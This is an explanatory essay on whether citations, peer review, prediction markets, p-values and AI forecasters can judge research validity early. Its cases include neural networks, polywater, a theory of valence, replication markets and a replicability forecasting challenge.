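Panels would not give exactly the same scores twice, so correlations between citations and panel scores also need a benchmark. Traag and Waltman modelled this uncertainty and found that in physics, clinical medicine and public health, citations agreed with the panels about as well as peer review would agree with itself. They conclude that citations may offer an alternative to peer review for assessing institutions in those fields.

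That conclusion concerns quality as panels judge it, which is different from validity. Traag's warning about famous journals also applies to universities, because affiliation can affect citations without affecting quality, and averaging more papers from the same university doesn't remove that bias. Panels also read papers without repeating the studies. Citations could therefore agree with panels on significance, the dimension that *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* links most closely to citations, even if neither is much help in finding the results that will fail when the studies are repeated.

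### How much of the gap is delay?

In psychology and economics, most of the gap between citations and validity seems to persist through the first decade or so. The papers Serra-Garcia and Gneezy studied had been in print for at least four years by 2019, and the yearly citation gap between failed and successful findings hardly changed after the replications were published. It narrowed by about one citation a year from a starting point of 16, which could be due to chance. Citing authors also did not become more likely to mention the failures. In psychology, 10% mentioned them in 2016, 21% in 2018 and 7% in 2019.

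The growing shortfall that Clark and colleagues found is the best evidence that the gap between citations and validity is partly due to delay. If the shortfall keeps growing, yearly citations may eventually better reflect what researchers know about a finding. Most of the failed replications are too recent to show how much better.

Total counts will correct much less because they keep every old citation. If a paper had 300 citations when its replication failed and then followed Clark and colleagues' averages for ten years, it would end with about 508 citations, 6% fewer than the 541 it would have had if nobody had repeated the study. Even if a retraction cut its yearly citations by 65%, it would end with about 384. A correction is easier to see in recent citations and in what the citing authors say.

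These estimates come mostly from selective journals in the social sciences. Citations might better separate those journals' papers from much weaker work, or might track validity better in fields where people use what they cite. But within the social and behavioural research that SCORE sampled, a reader who knows nothing else about a positive finding can estimate the odds that it will replicate as roughly even, and a high citation count is little reason to change that estimate.

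Errors also get corrected only if someone checks the result. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* looked for replications of 89 heavily cited medical studies and found suitable ones for only 24. More years of citations would not show whether the results of the other 65 hold.

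## How do these delays affect a new research programme?

Slow recognition hurts a new research programme more than it hurts a single paper, because a programme needs people, money and reviewers in the meantime. The delay can explain why a sound programme looks unimpressive in its early years, but a lack of early recognition is not evidence that a programme is sound, since most unsound programmes go unnoticed too.

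A research programme is a series of studies and theories that share core assumptions and develop over years. It is sound if those assumptions are true or, when the programme develops a method, if the method works as its developers expect.

### Why a programme can't simply wait

A paper can still be useful after decades of neglect. Freundlich's 1906 paper on adsorption got most of its readers almost a century after publication, and chemists could still use it when they needed it. A neglected research programme is harder to revive because it depends on people who need salaries, equipment and students. If they go without these for ten years, most will move to other work and take with them skills that they never wrote down.

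A programme's small size also limits how many citations its papers can get. Suppose, as an invented example, that ten researchers each publish two papers a year. Even if all 20 papers cite the programme's founding work, that work will take five years to reach 100 citations, all from insiders. In a field that publishes 10,000 papers a year, a paper would reach 100 citations in one year if 1% of those papers cited it. Field normalisation doesn't fix this, because databases usually classify the programme under a large established field and compare its papers with that field's average.

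Low citation counts can then keep the programme small. A hiring committee that sees few citations may choose someone else, and the rejected researcher will not train the students who might have written the next papers citing the work. The committee's decision may be reasonable given the evidence it has, but it helps keep the count low when the next committee looks.

Peer review is also less informative for a new programme. In an established field, journal editors know whom to ask for reviews. A new programme may have no journal of its own, so editors send its papers either to reviewers from neighbouring fields or to the few insiders. Reviewers from neighbouring fields may not know the methods and may reject good work because it is unfamiliar. Insiders want the programme to succeed, and may accept weak work because they share its assumptions.

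Researchers in a young field may not agree on what a good result is. In an online discussion of AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend, one participant doubted that researchers agreed about what counted as progress. The participant suggested checking how highly researchers had originally rated older results that the field now regards as progress. This would show whether early judgements last, but it would be weaker evidence that they are right, because the same small community would supply both sets of ratings.

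### Neural networks before 2012

A neural network is a program that passes numbers through layers of simple units and learns by adjusting the connections between the units. Frank Rosenblatt developed an early version, the perceptron, in the late 1950s. Interest faded after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved in 1969 that the simplest perceptrons could not compute some basic functions. Interest revived in 1986, when David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams showed in *Nature* how a method called backpropagation could train networks with several layers. By the late 1990s, banks were reading cheques with networks that Yann LeCun and colleagues had developed at Bell Labs.

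Most machine-learning researchers nevertheless preferred other methods, especially support vector machines, which had a clearer mathematical theory and were easier to train. They had little reason to change at the time. On a standard test of 10,000 handwritten digits, a support vector machine misread 56 in 2002 and a neural network misread 40 in 2003. Both results were excellent, and a difference of 16 digits was not strong evidence that networks would soon be far ahead.

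Neural networks improve greatly with more data and computing power, but for years researchers had too little of either to show it. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton trained a large network on 1.2 million labelled photographs, using two graphics processors. They entered it in the ImageNet competition, where each program got five guesses at the main object in a photograph. Their network missed 15.3% of the time, compared with 26.2% for the runner-up. Computer vision researchers switched to neural networks within a few years, and the leading AI systems of 2026 are built on them.

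Suitable reviewers remained hard to find until the breakthrough. Earlier in 2012, a leading computer vision conference rejected a paper from LeCun's group that reported the best results so far on three standard datasets. LeCun complained that the reviewers had treated learning visual features from data as a weakness. Most systems then used features designed by engineers. Krizhevsky's network won the ImageNet competition with learned features a few months later.

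But neglect explains only part of the wait. Neural network researchers had their own journals and an annual conference from the late 1980s, and the 1986 paper was well known. A network the size of Krizhevsky's would have been impractical in 1995 no matter how much funding was available. The greater danger of neglect was that nobody would still know how to train networks when the data and hardware became available. A small group kept working on them, partly with money from the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research, which began funding a programme under Hinton in 2004.

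### Polywater around 1970

People remember neural networks because they succeeded, so the case has the same selection problem as a collection of sleeping beauties. Polywater is a useful comparison because scientists ignored it at first, then wrote hundreds of papers about it even though it did not exist.

In the early 1960s Nikolai Fedyakin studied water at a technological institute in Kostroma, a quiet corner of the Soviet Union according to Distillations' *The Rise and Fall of Polywater* (2020). He found that water vapour condensing in thin quartz tubes seemed to form a liquid with abnormal freezing and boiling points. The liquid also became denser when it froze, whereas ordinary water expands. According to Slate (2013), Fedyakin published the discovery in Russian in 1962, and the eminent Soviet scientist Boris Deryagin soon took over the work. Deryagin presented it in England in 1966 and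 in the United States in 1967. One scientist recalled that many colleagues in the United States treated it almost as a joke.

Ackermann (2006), in *Indicators of Failed Information Epidemics in the Scientific Journal Literature*, counted 445 publications on polywater.

| Year | Publications on polywater |
|---|---|
| 1962–66 | 17 |
| 1967 | 18 |
| 1968 | 20 |
| 1969 | 55 |
| 1970 | 132 |
| 1971 | 129 |
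| 1972 | 56 |
| 1973 | 13 |
| 1974 | 5 |

Ackermann attributes the slow start to the Cold War and to the original papers being published in Russian journals. The boom began in 1969, when an American group reported in *Science* that it had confirmed the discovery. A supporter in 1968 could have said, correctly, that recognition was merely lagging, because it came the following year even though the claimed discovery was false.

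Of 89 articles from 1970 in journals that the Science Citation Index covered, 43 appeared in multidisciplinary journals such as *Nature*, so the literature was not confined to obscure journals. Ackermann found in *Bibliometrics of a controversial scientific literature* that self-citations had an insignificant effect on the citation counts.

Direct checks ended the polywater programme. In January 1971, Science News' *By the sweat of their brow* reported that doubts were growing because supporters kept failing to make convincingly large amounts of the liquid. Denis Rousseau of Bell Labs found that human sweat and polywater had very similar infrared spectra, which suggested that the polywater samples were contaminated. By 1973 scientists had confirmed that impurities explained the strange properties, and Deryagin conceded the point. Sceptics had also objected early on that if polywater was more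 stable than ordinary water, as some supporters believed, the oceans should have turned into it long ago.

Some of the papers in the boom were attempts to test or refute the claim, so a large literature can reflect doubt as well as belief. Checking the claim may have hurt scientists' careers. Diamond (2009), in *The Career Consequences of a Mistaken Research Project*, found that scientists who wrote about polywater, whether for or against it, later received fewer citations than scientists who never had. Diamond puts the lifetime value of the lost citations at roughly $13,000 to $19,000. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but a penalty for sceptics would discourage the people who could expose a mistaken programme early.

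The pattern of growth and decline in polywater research could not have shown in time that the programme would fail. Ackermann looked for features that polywater shared with cold fusion, the 1989 claim that nuclear fusion could take place in a simple tabletop experiment. In both cases, the numbers of authors and papers rose quickly and then fell. The fall only appears once a programme is already collapsing. A rapid rise can also occur in sound research, as it did with pulsars in 1968 and 1969, but Ackermann compared the two programmes with science in general, not with successful new fields. A failed programme can last a long time. Cold fusion produced 320 publications in 1990 and still produced 20 in 2001.

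### A dispute over a theory of pleasure and pain

People usually have to judge a research programme before they know how it will turn out, and it can be hard to agree on what to look for. This happened in September 2021 on the Effective Altruism Forum, a website for people who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible. Forum users were discussing the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), a small nonprofit that studies consciousness, and its Symmetry Theory of Valence. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience is.

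Mike Johnson, a co-founder of QRI, proposed the symmetry theory of valence in a short book in 2016. He assumed that each moment of experience has a mathematical object that exactly describes it, and proposed that the more symmetrical this object is, the more pleasant the experience. QRI's *Symmetry Theory of Valence* presents this as a law of nature for every conscious system, not as a rule of thumb about human brains.

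Nobody knows how to write down such an object for a real brain, so QRI planned to use a substitute that it could calculate from brain scans:

- A functional MRI scanner, which tracks changes in blood oxygen, records a person's brain activity.
- A method by the neuroscientist Selen Atasoy breaks the activity down into the brain's natural resonances, much as a listener might work out which piano notes make up a chord.
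- QRI's algorithm compares the resonances in pairs and adds up how far they harmonise or clash.

If the symmetry theory of valence is right and the substitute measure is good, pleasant states should show more harmony. Johnson's *A Primer on the Symmetry Theory of Valence* (2021), which started the discussion, called the theory a full empirical theory of suffering but reported no test of it.

A forum member called Linch proposed four questions that people could forecast and bet on. Johnson gave rough answers to all of them.

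| Linch's question | Johnson's answer in 2021 |
|---|---|
| By the end of 2026, will a single neuroscience paper by Johnson or his co-founder Andrés Gómez-Emilsson have more than 100 citations? | Possible |
| By the end of 2031, will academics have cited articles on the theory by QRI or its affiliates more than 3,000 times? | Unlikely |
| In 2031, will QRI exist and have a budget above $250,000 a year? | Likely |
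| In 2031, will Luke Muehlhauser, an outsider who had studied related questions, say that the theory is substantively true? | Unlikely |

Linch thought citations were an imperfect guide, since academics could be too conservative or fall for false ideas. But a correct theory of pleasure and pain should create a new subfield, and by that standard 3,000 citations did not seem many. The main paper on Karl Friston's free energy principle, an influential theory of how the brain works, had almost 5,000. The question about Muehlhauser was meant to get closer to the truth of the theory by asking an informed person with no stake in it. Linch would have preferred a panel of outsiders with differing views, but couldn't quickly turn that into a precise question.

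This argument's weak point is its timing. A correct theory might well create a subfield eventually, but it could do so by 2031 only if other researchers had tested it and built on it by then. An incorrect theory can also create a subfield for a while, as the polywater papers show.

Johnson replied that 100 citations is a lot for many kinds of paper. He pointed out that the most cited papers tend to describe methods, and that even Atasoy's original work on brain resonances had only 208 citations. He also thought a small organisation might do better to spend its money on helping people than on academic articles. He suggested two other signs of success: endorsements from distinguished scientists, and a theory-inspired device that people could buy or that laboratories used. He said QRI had already succeeded by some measures.

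Endorsements are good evidence if the endorsers are independent and have examined the data. But a programme chooses its own advisers, and it can usually find a few supporters among the many scientists it could approach. EA Forum's *Qualia Research Institute* notes that QRI's advisers since 2021 have included Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, and the philosopher David Pearce. Their support may be sincere and well informed, but they are not a neutral panel.

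How well a working device supports the theory behind it depends on why the device succeeds. LeCun's cheque readers were good evidence for neural networks because anyone could count the misread cheques, and the network itself did the reading. By contrast, a device that plays soothing sounds and vibrations could sell well even if its theory were false, because people might feel better from resting, enjoying the music or expecting it to work.

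Abby Hoskin, a neuroscientist then completing a doctorate, proposed a more direct test, in which QRI would put people in a scanner, have them do things that made them feel peaceful or suffer, and see whether its harmony score changed. She suggested that electroencephalography (EEG), which records electrical activity through the scalp, would be much cheaper than MRI. She also objected that nobody had explained why disharmony in the brain should hurt.

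Johnson agreed she was right to ask for data, but said he had none yet because scanner data were noisy, QRI had little money, and its algorithm still needed checking on sound recordings. He also said EEG could not locate brain activity precisely enough. He preferred to start with extreme pleasure, using brain recordings of people who had taken MDMA or entered jhanas, deep meditative states that practitioners often describe as blissful. He expected brain activity to be steadier in those states, and hoped to have a paper under review within six months.

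Some of these difficulties were real. Hoskin accepted that she didn't know how hard it would be to calculate the resonances from EEG. Johnson's plan was difficult too, because drugs and meditation also change people's breathing, movement and attention. A higher harmony score in those states might reflect any of these changes, so QRI would still need to compare them carefully with neutral or unpleasant states.

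Hoskin's test is the most direct check of the theory proposed in the discussion, and its result would not depend on how many people had heard of QRI. Practical obstacles explain why the evidence was missing but do not make up for its absence. Another commenter suggested a reasonable minimum for a poorly funded group, which was that a study could be tiny and have limited statistical power as long as outsiders could see any promising result.

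Even a successful test would not have persuaded everyone. In an earlier discussion, one critic said he could accept QRI's predictions and mathematics without accepting its claim about experience. A later reviewer of Johnson's book thought correlations with brain states would show little without a fuller theory of consciousness. These critics doubted the theory but disagreed about what evidence should change their minds.

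### How the 2026 question stands

The answer to Linch's first question is almost certainly no. The clearest candidate is Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's *Don't forget the boundary problem!* (2023), a paper on consciousness in *Frontiers in Human Neuroscience*. In February 2026, the publisher's page showed 18,034 views but only four citations. Other databases may list more, but the paper would need another 97 to pass the threshold. Johnson's best-known works are a short book and essays on his own website, which journal databases mostly don't cover.

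This outcome is very weak evidence against the theory, because the paper is about why one person's conscious experience has a boundary and doesn't merge with its surroundings, not about symmetry and pleasure. Another peer-reviewed paper from QRI, Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (2023), concerns pleasure and pain but doesn't test symmetry. It reports a survey of 97 adults, over half of whom said that their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If either paper had become famous, the answer to Linch's question could have been yes without anyone learning whether symmetry makes experiences pleasant.

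The count may also be low because few other researchers had a reason to cite the work. QRI's *Qualia Research Institute* says that thousands of papers on consciousness appear every year but that, as of 2024, its own work was "virtually unique". Johnson, who proposed the theory, had also left the programme by the time he published a new paper in 2023, according to QRI's *PrincipiaQualia*.

The lack of a published test is more informative than the lack of citations. Johnson's 2023 paper proposed new experiments, but in September 2026 QRI's page on the theory still reported no experimental result. The theory has therefore gained little support since 2021, when its authors expected results soon. It could still be true, since nobody appears to have run the decisive experiment and seen it fail. *Electroencephalogram recordings in Jhana states* (Fabus, Zerfas and colleagues, 2026) provides an open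 dataset on the kind of meditation that Johnson wanted to study, so outsiders may now be able to try a rough version of the test, although his doubts about EEG would still apply.

### Lakatos: does the programme predict anything new?

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher of science, proposed a test of research programmes in 1970 that doesn't depend on their popularity. He observed that when a prediction fails, scientists rarely give up the programme's core assumptions. They usually change a surrounding assumption instead, such as a claim about how an instrument works. Lakatos called these surrounding assumptions the protective belt, and he thought changing them was often reasonable. His test is whether the change leads to new discoveries or only explains away the failure.

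In the nineteenth century, Urbain Le Verrier twice protected Newton's theory from an awkward observation by proposing an unknown planet, but only the first proposal led to a discovery. Uranus was not moving as the theory predicted, so he calculated where a planet would have to be to explain its motion. In 1846 observers found Neptune within one degree of that position. Mercury's orbit also differed slightly from the theory's prediction, but nobody ever found the planet he proposed to explain it.

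Lakatos called a programme theoretically progressive if its changes predict new facts, and empirically progressive if observations confirm some of those predictions. He called it degenerating if its changes only accommodate facts that others have already found. Elie Zahar later argued that a known fact can also count as new if nobody used it to construct the theory. The theory then deserves credit for explaining the fact, because it could not have been fitted to it.

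By this standard, neural network research was progressive. Its supporters predicted that, with enough data, networks would learn better features than engineers could design, and the 2012 competition confirmed this. Polywater researchers predicted that careful laboratories could make larger and purer samples. When the laboratories failed to do so and others found impurities, supporters could still blame poor preparation, but that explanation led to no new discovery.

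The Symmetry Theory of Valence makes at least one bold prediction. In the forum discussion, Gómez-Emilsson said that a person should still feel good if researchers suppressed the brain's pleasure centres while creating large-scale harmony in some other way, but not if they activated the pleasure centres and blocked the harmony. Most theories of pleasure would not predict this. The prediction makes the theory theoretically progressive in Lakatos's sense, but nobody has reported the confirmation that would make it empirically progressive.

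The theory also has a thick protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that could be blamed for a failed experiment. In the earlier discussion, Johnson gave rough probabilities, which he said he held loosely. He thought there was at least an 80% chance that experiences have exact mathematical descriptions, and a 95% chance that the symmetry theory was right if they do. Together, these give the theory about a 76% chance of being right. He put the chance that QRI's harmony score was a good measure of symmetry at 70%, so an experiment using the score could fail even if the theory were right.

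A calculation shows how much this protects the theory. Assume, for simplicity, that the experiment always succeeds if the theory and the score are both right, always fails if the theory is right but the score is bad, and succeeds 10% of the time if the theory is wrong. Someone who gave the theory a 76% chance before the experiment would still give it a 51% chance after a failure. This is rational, but it means the experiment is much less risky for the theory than it first appears. QRI could strengthen the test by first showing, on data that don't involve pleasure, that the score measures symmetry.

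Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's test can never show that scientists should abandon a programme, because a degenerating programme may always recover. Lakatos accepted that it might. He wanted critics to be lenient with young programmes, and thought that scientists could rationally stay with a failing one as long as they admitted its record, but that journals and funders could reasonably reject it. The test is therefore more useful for describing how a programme has done so far than for deciding when to abandon it, and a very young programme may have almost no record to describe.

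### Laudan: accepting a theory and pursuing it

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as if it were true, from pursuing it, which means spending time working on it. He argued that scientists should accept the theory that has solved the most important problems overall, but may reasonably pursue a newer one that is solving problems at a faster rate.

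This distinction makes it easier to judge earlier decisions fairly. In 2005, a computer scientist could reasonably have used support vector machines for a practical task and still spent part of the week on neural networks. In 1969, a chemist could reasonably have spent a month trying to make polywater without believing in it. The mistake was treating polywater as established when it had not been confirmed.

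Some of the anger in the forum discussion also came from confusing the two decisions. Hoskin said she wished Johnson had presented a cool idea and asked what people thought, instead of announcing a full empirical theory with nothing to back it up. One of QRI's defenders argued that donors who look for rare, large successes should expect to fund some ideas that turn out to be nonsense. A critic answered that honesty and rigour mattered more. The defender was giving a reason to pursue the theory, while Hoskin was mainly objecting that Johnson had presented it as if people should already accept it, so a reader could consistently agree with both.

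Laudan's rule can fail for a new programme, which may have no rate of progress to measure, or a misleading one. Research on polywater, for example, seemed to be advancing very quickly in 1969. An alternative is to compare the cost of the next test with what success would be worth. Suppose a test costs $50,000, the theory has a 5% chance of being right, and knowing that it is right would be worth $5 million. The expected benefit is up to $250,000, which is more than the cost, even though the theory is probably false.

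That calculation is easy to abuse, because the people who propose a theory usually also estimate its value, and they can justify a weak idea by claiming an enormous benefit. It makes more sense to fund a cheap, demanding test first and increase the funding only if the theory passes. This limits the loss on a false theory and gives a neglected programme a way to earn support without waiting for citations.

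### How much does neglect change the odds?

Recognition lags behind merit, as defenders of neglected programmes often say, but this lag is weaker evidence about a particular programme than it may seem. The following example shows why, using invented numbers rather than estimates for QRI or any other real programme.

Suppose that 500 of 10,000 new programmes are sound and the other 9,500 are unsound. After five years, 70% of the sound programmes and 95% of the unsound ones are still uncited. Researchers can also run a test that 80% of sound programmes and 10% of unsound ones pass.

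| Group | Sound programmes | Unsound programmes | Share that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| All programmes | 500 | 9,500 | 5% |
| Uncited after five years | 350 | 9,025 | 3.7% |
| Cited within five years | 150 | 475 | 24% |
| Pass the test | 400 | 950 | 30% |
| Fail the test | 100 | 8,550 | 1.2% |
| Uncited, but pass the test | 280 | about 903 | 24% |

The last row assumes that being uncited makes no difference to whether a sound programme, or an unsound one, passes.

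Being uncited lowers a programme's chance of being sound from 5% to about 3.7%. The drop is this small because recognition is delayed. If only 5% of sound programmes were still uncited after five years, being uncited would lower the chance to about 0.3%. A defender of a new programme can therefore fairly say that a lack of citations is a poor reason to dismiss it.

But the delay does not raise a programme's chance of being sound above 5%. Neglect could count in its favour only if sound programmes were neglected more often than unsound ones. This may happen in some fields, such as those where false claims are more exciting than true ones. Even then, the effect is small if most unsound programmes are neglected too. If every sound programme and 95% of unsound ones went uncited for five years, being uncited would raise the chance only from 5% to 5.2%.

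The table probably overstates how useful citations are as evidence. In it, sound programmes are six times as likely as unsound ones to be cited early, but in psychology, citations barely distinguish findings that replicate from those that don't. If 30% of sound programmes and 25% of unsound ones were cited within five years, being cited would raise the chance that a programme is sound only from 5% to 5.9%, and being uncited would lower it to 4.7%. Citations would then be almost no evidence either way, and the hundreds of papers on polywater would have been little reason to believe in it.

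A good test is much more informative. Passing one raises the chance from 5% to about 30%, or to about 24% if the programme is uncited. Passing a second, independent test of the same quality would raise the uncited programme's chance to about 71%.

These gains depend on unsound programmes rarely passing the test. If 60% of them passed, a pass would raise the chance only from 5% to 6.6%. For example, Johnson mentioned that people enjoy music and dislike the sound of nails on a chalkboard, which fits the symmetry theory, but he acknowledged that this is only circumstantial evidence. Everyone already knew it, and many other theories of pleasure could explain it as well. An experiment in which harmony and activity in the pleasure centres changed in opposite directions would be much harder for a false theory to pass.

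## Can the validity of a result be judged before citations and consensus arrive?

Researchers can often judge validity early, but how well they can do so depends on the field. In psychology and economics, researchers who forecast whether a published experiment will replicate are correct about 70% of the time, and a simple rule using the strength of the original evidence does almost as well. In mathematics, a computer can check a proof as soon as someone writes it in a suitable language.

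### How a replication market works

In a replication market, researchers bet on whether a study will replicate. The organisers arrange the replications and define success, usually as a statistically significant effect in the same direction as the original. Traders buy contracts that pay a fixed amount if the study replicates and nothing if it fails. If a contract pays $1 and trades at 60 cents, the price implies roughly a 60% chance of success.

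With only a few dozen traders, a buyer may not find a seller, so a computer program takes the other side of every trade and adjusts the price. Camerer, Dreber and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*, used this rule in their simpler markets:

price = e^(s/b) / (1 + e^(s/b))

Here s is the number of success contracts the program has sold minus the number of failure contracts it has sold, and b, set to 100, controls how slowly the price moves. At the start s is 0, so the price is 0.50.

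Suppose each contract pays one token if its outcome occurs. Ana thinks a study has a 70% chance of replicating, so she buys success contracts until their price reaches 0.70. She gets about 85 contracts for 51 tokens. Ben thinks the chance is only 40%, but he is willing to risk just 15 tokens. He buys about 44 contracts that pay if the study fails, which lowers the price of a success contract to 0.60. If trading stops there, the market's forecast is a 60% chance of replication. If the study replicates, Ana receives 85 tokens and Ben gets nothing. Camerer and colleagues paid 50 cents a token, so at that rate Ana would receive about $42.

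A survey is simpler than a market because the organisers just ask each person for a probability and average the answers. A market lets confident people bet more and lets everyone learn from the price, but this helps only if the confident people know more.

### How accurate are the forecasts?

In *Using prediction markets to estimate the reproducibility of scientific research*, Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues (2015) gave traders $100 each to bet over two weeks on whether 44 psychology studies would replicate when other teams repeated them. Of the 41 replications that finished in time, the markets predicted 29 correctly (71%), counting a price above 50% as a prediction of success. The average survey answer was right for 23 of 40 (58%). Giving more weight to people who called themselves experts lowered that to 50%.

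Since 25 of the 41 replications failed, someone who always predicted failure would have been right 61% of the time. Schimmack's *Prediction Markets of Replicability* (2021) raises this objection and notes that the markets were right about nine times in ten in the first of two rounds, but only about half the time in the second.

But counting correct predictions is a harsh way to judge probabilities, because studies with a 60% chance of replicating should fail 40% of the time. Dreber and colleagues calculated that even if every market price had matched the study's true chance of replicating, only 69% of the predictions would have been expected to be correct.

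Camerer and colleagues ran prediction markets on whether 21 social science experiments from *Nature* and *Science* would replicate. The markets and the survey each predicted 18 outcomes correctly. The replications used much larger samples than the originals, which probably made the outcomes easier to predict. One group of traders forecast only the first stage of data collection. Their prices had a rank correlation of 0.51 with the first-stage results and 0.78 with the final results, after the researchers had recruited more participants for studies that failed at first. Some apparent forecasting errors may therefore have been errors in the smaller first-stage replications, though with 21 studies a few changed outcomes can move the correlation a lot.

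*Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) combined these two projects with two others. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the score from making the same prediction for every study, using whichever prediction scored better.

| Project | Findings | Replicated | Markets right | Survey right | Same guess every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychology (Dreber and colleagues) | 40 | 15 | 70% | 58% | 63% |
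| Experimental economics | 18 | 11 | 61% | 61% | 61% |
| Psychology (Many Labs 2) | 24 | 11 | 75% | 67% | 54% |
| *Nature* and *Science* (Camerer and colleagues) | 21 | 13 | 86% | 86% | 62% |
| All | 103 | 50 | 73% | 66% | 51% |

The markets had a smaller average error than the surveys, 0.38 against 0.42, but the difference could be chance. The error is the distance between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. An organiser with little money would lose little accuracy by running only a survey.

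Forecasters were too optimistic. The average market price implied a 63% chance of replication, but only 49% of the findings replicated. The markets were more reliable when they predicted failure. Of the 31 findings they expected to fail, 28 did, while only 47 of the 72 they expected to succeed replicated.

Newer tests give similar or slightly weaker results. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) covered well-known psychology studies, half of which had over 1,000 citations. Sixteen of the 28 replicated, and markets and surveys each predicted 18 of the outcomes correctly (64%). In the SCORE programme, forecasters assessed 3,000 papers. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science* checked the forecasts against 37 replications and found that markets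 were right 73% of the time and structured group discussions 68%.

A forecast could help a funder decide which findings most need checking, even when it isn't accurate enough to replace a replication. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, had 162 social scientists trade on whether 41 online experiments would replicate, and used the prices to choose which ones to repeat. Of the 12 studies with the highest prices, 83% replicated, compared with 33% of the 12 with the lowest.

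Prediction markets also need someone to run at least some replications, or the contracts can't pay out. Dreber and colleagues suggest opening markets on many studies and then replicating a few at random. Traders would have a reason to bet carefully on every study because they wouldn't know which would be replicated.

All of these forecasters could read a finished study. *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes* found little evidence that researchers could predict the results of tests of 22 new hypotheses. Judging a research programme that has not yet run its main experiment is closer to this task than to judging a finished study.

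### Which features of a paper predict failure?

Weak statistical evidence is the most useful warning sign. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as strong as the one observed if there were no real effect, and researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value is below 0.05. In Gordon and colleagues' data, about 74% of findings with a p-value of 0.005 or less replicated, compared with 28% of those with a higher p-value.

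Anyone can apply this rule on the day a paper appears. Schimmack's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* calculates that it was right for 74 of the 103 findings, one fewer than the markets. Prices and p-values each contained predictive information that the other lacked, so the traders were using more than the p-value. But trading doesn't always improve on predictions from p-values. In *Predicting the replicability of social and behavioural science claims in COVID-19 preprints*, organisers set the opening prices from p-values, and those prices were right 76% of the time. After trading, prices were right 69% of the time, a drop that could easily be due to chance.

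A p-value just below 0.05 is weak evidence. Suppose a study's estimate is 1.96 standard errors from zero, which gives p = 0.05. If the true effect were exactly that large, half of all replications of the same size would give a smaller estimate and miss significance.

The true effect is probably smaller than reported, because luck often inflates results that only just pass the threshold. Suppose true effects in a field, measured in standard errors, follow a normal distribution around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The best estimate of this study's true effect is then half the reported one, and the chance of a significant replication is about 21%.

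Vu and Faridani (2026), in *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, estimated the actual spread of effects in three fields. For a finding with p = 0.05, the chance that a replication of the same size would succeed was 25% in experimental economics and as low as 10% in the other fields. In economics, the chance rose to 40% at p = 0.01, but reaching 80% required a p-value below 0.00006. Their model's forecasts had a smaller average squared error than those of prediction markets, although the model used far less information.

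These low chances arise because the original studies were too small, not because of publication bias. If journals prefer significant results, more papers with p = 0.05 get published relative to papers with p = 0.20, but the mix of true effects behind the p = 0.05 results stays the same. Replication projects usually recruit larger samples, which Vu and Faridani estimate raised success rates by 30% to 36% in the three projects they examined.

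Small samples are a warning sign for the same reason. In a small study only a large estimate can reach significance, so the significant estimates tend to be exaggerated. But sample size alone is an unreliable guide. Camerer and colleagues found almost no relationship between how many participants a study had and whether it replicated in their 21 studies, perhaps because researchers who expect a large effect sensibly recruit fewer people.

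*Predicting the replicability of social science lab experiments* (2019) trained a statistical model on features of this kind and tested it on replications it had not seen, where it predicted 71% of the outcomes correctly. Useful features included sample size, effect size, and whether the paper reported a main effect or an interaction. A main effect is a simple difference, such as whether a message increases donations. An interaction is a difference between differences, such as whether the message works better on young people than on old people. In a balanced experiment with four groups, the uncertainty about an interaction is twice as large as the uncertainty about a main effect, so detecting an interaction of the same size takes four times as many participants.

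Surprising claims should also fail to replicate more often, because after one positive result an unlikely claim is still much less certain than a plausible one. Dreber and colleagues used their prediction market prices to estimate that the typical psychology hypothesis had about a 9% chance of being true before it was tested. The original positive result raised this to 56%. A successful replication then raised it to 98%, while a failed one lowered it to 6%. These estimates depend on traders' beliefs, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of surprising and unsurprising claims would be.

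They also depend on treating each hypothesis as simply true or false. Vu and Faridani allow effects of any size, and they attribute many failed replications to real effects that the study was too small to detect reliably. For a finding in experimental economics with p = 0.05, they put the chance that the true effect is close to zero at 16%. A failed replication of the same size raises that chance only to 21%, while a successful one lowers it to 2%. Expecting a result to fail a replication is therefore not enough reason to assume that it is false.

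### Can AI systems forecast replications?

Early AI systems could not reliably judge a result's validity before citations and consensus arrived. *Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) reports that scores from the systems three teams built for SCORE modestly resembled human judgments but did not separate claims that replicated from those that failed to replicate.

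In 2025 the Center for Open Science, a nonprofit that organises replication projects, started a public competition. It graded entries with the Brier score, the average of

(forecast − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the claim replicates and 0.64 if it fails. Someone who answers 0.5 every time scores 0.25, so a system has to score below 0.25 to show that it adds anything.

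| Round | Claims | Teams that scored below 0.25 | Top-rated fifth that replicated | Bottom-rated fifth that replicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 132 | 0 of 10 | 4 points more than the bottom fifth | – |
| 2 | 130 | 15 of 15 | 78% | 33% |
| 3 | 41 | 8 of 15 | 61% | 29% |

Median accuracy rose from 51% to 63% between the first two rounds, according to *Predicting Replicability Challenge*. One likely reason is that the teams could train their systems on the first round's results. The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results* gives some reasons for the later decline. The third round used claims about health behaviour instead of claims from SCORE, and fewer of them replicated. It was also much smaller, so chance had more influence.

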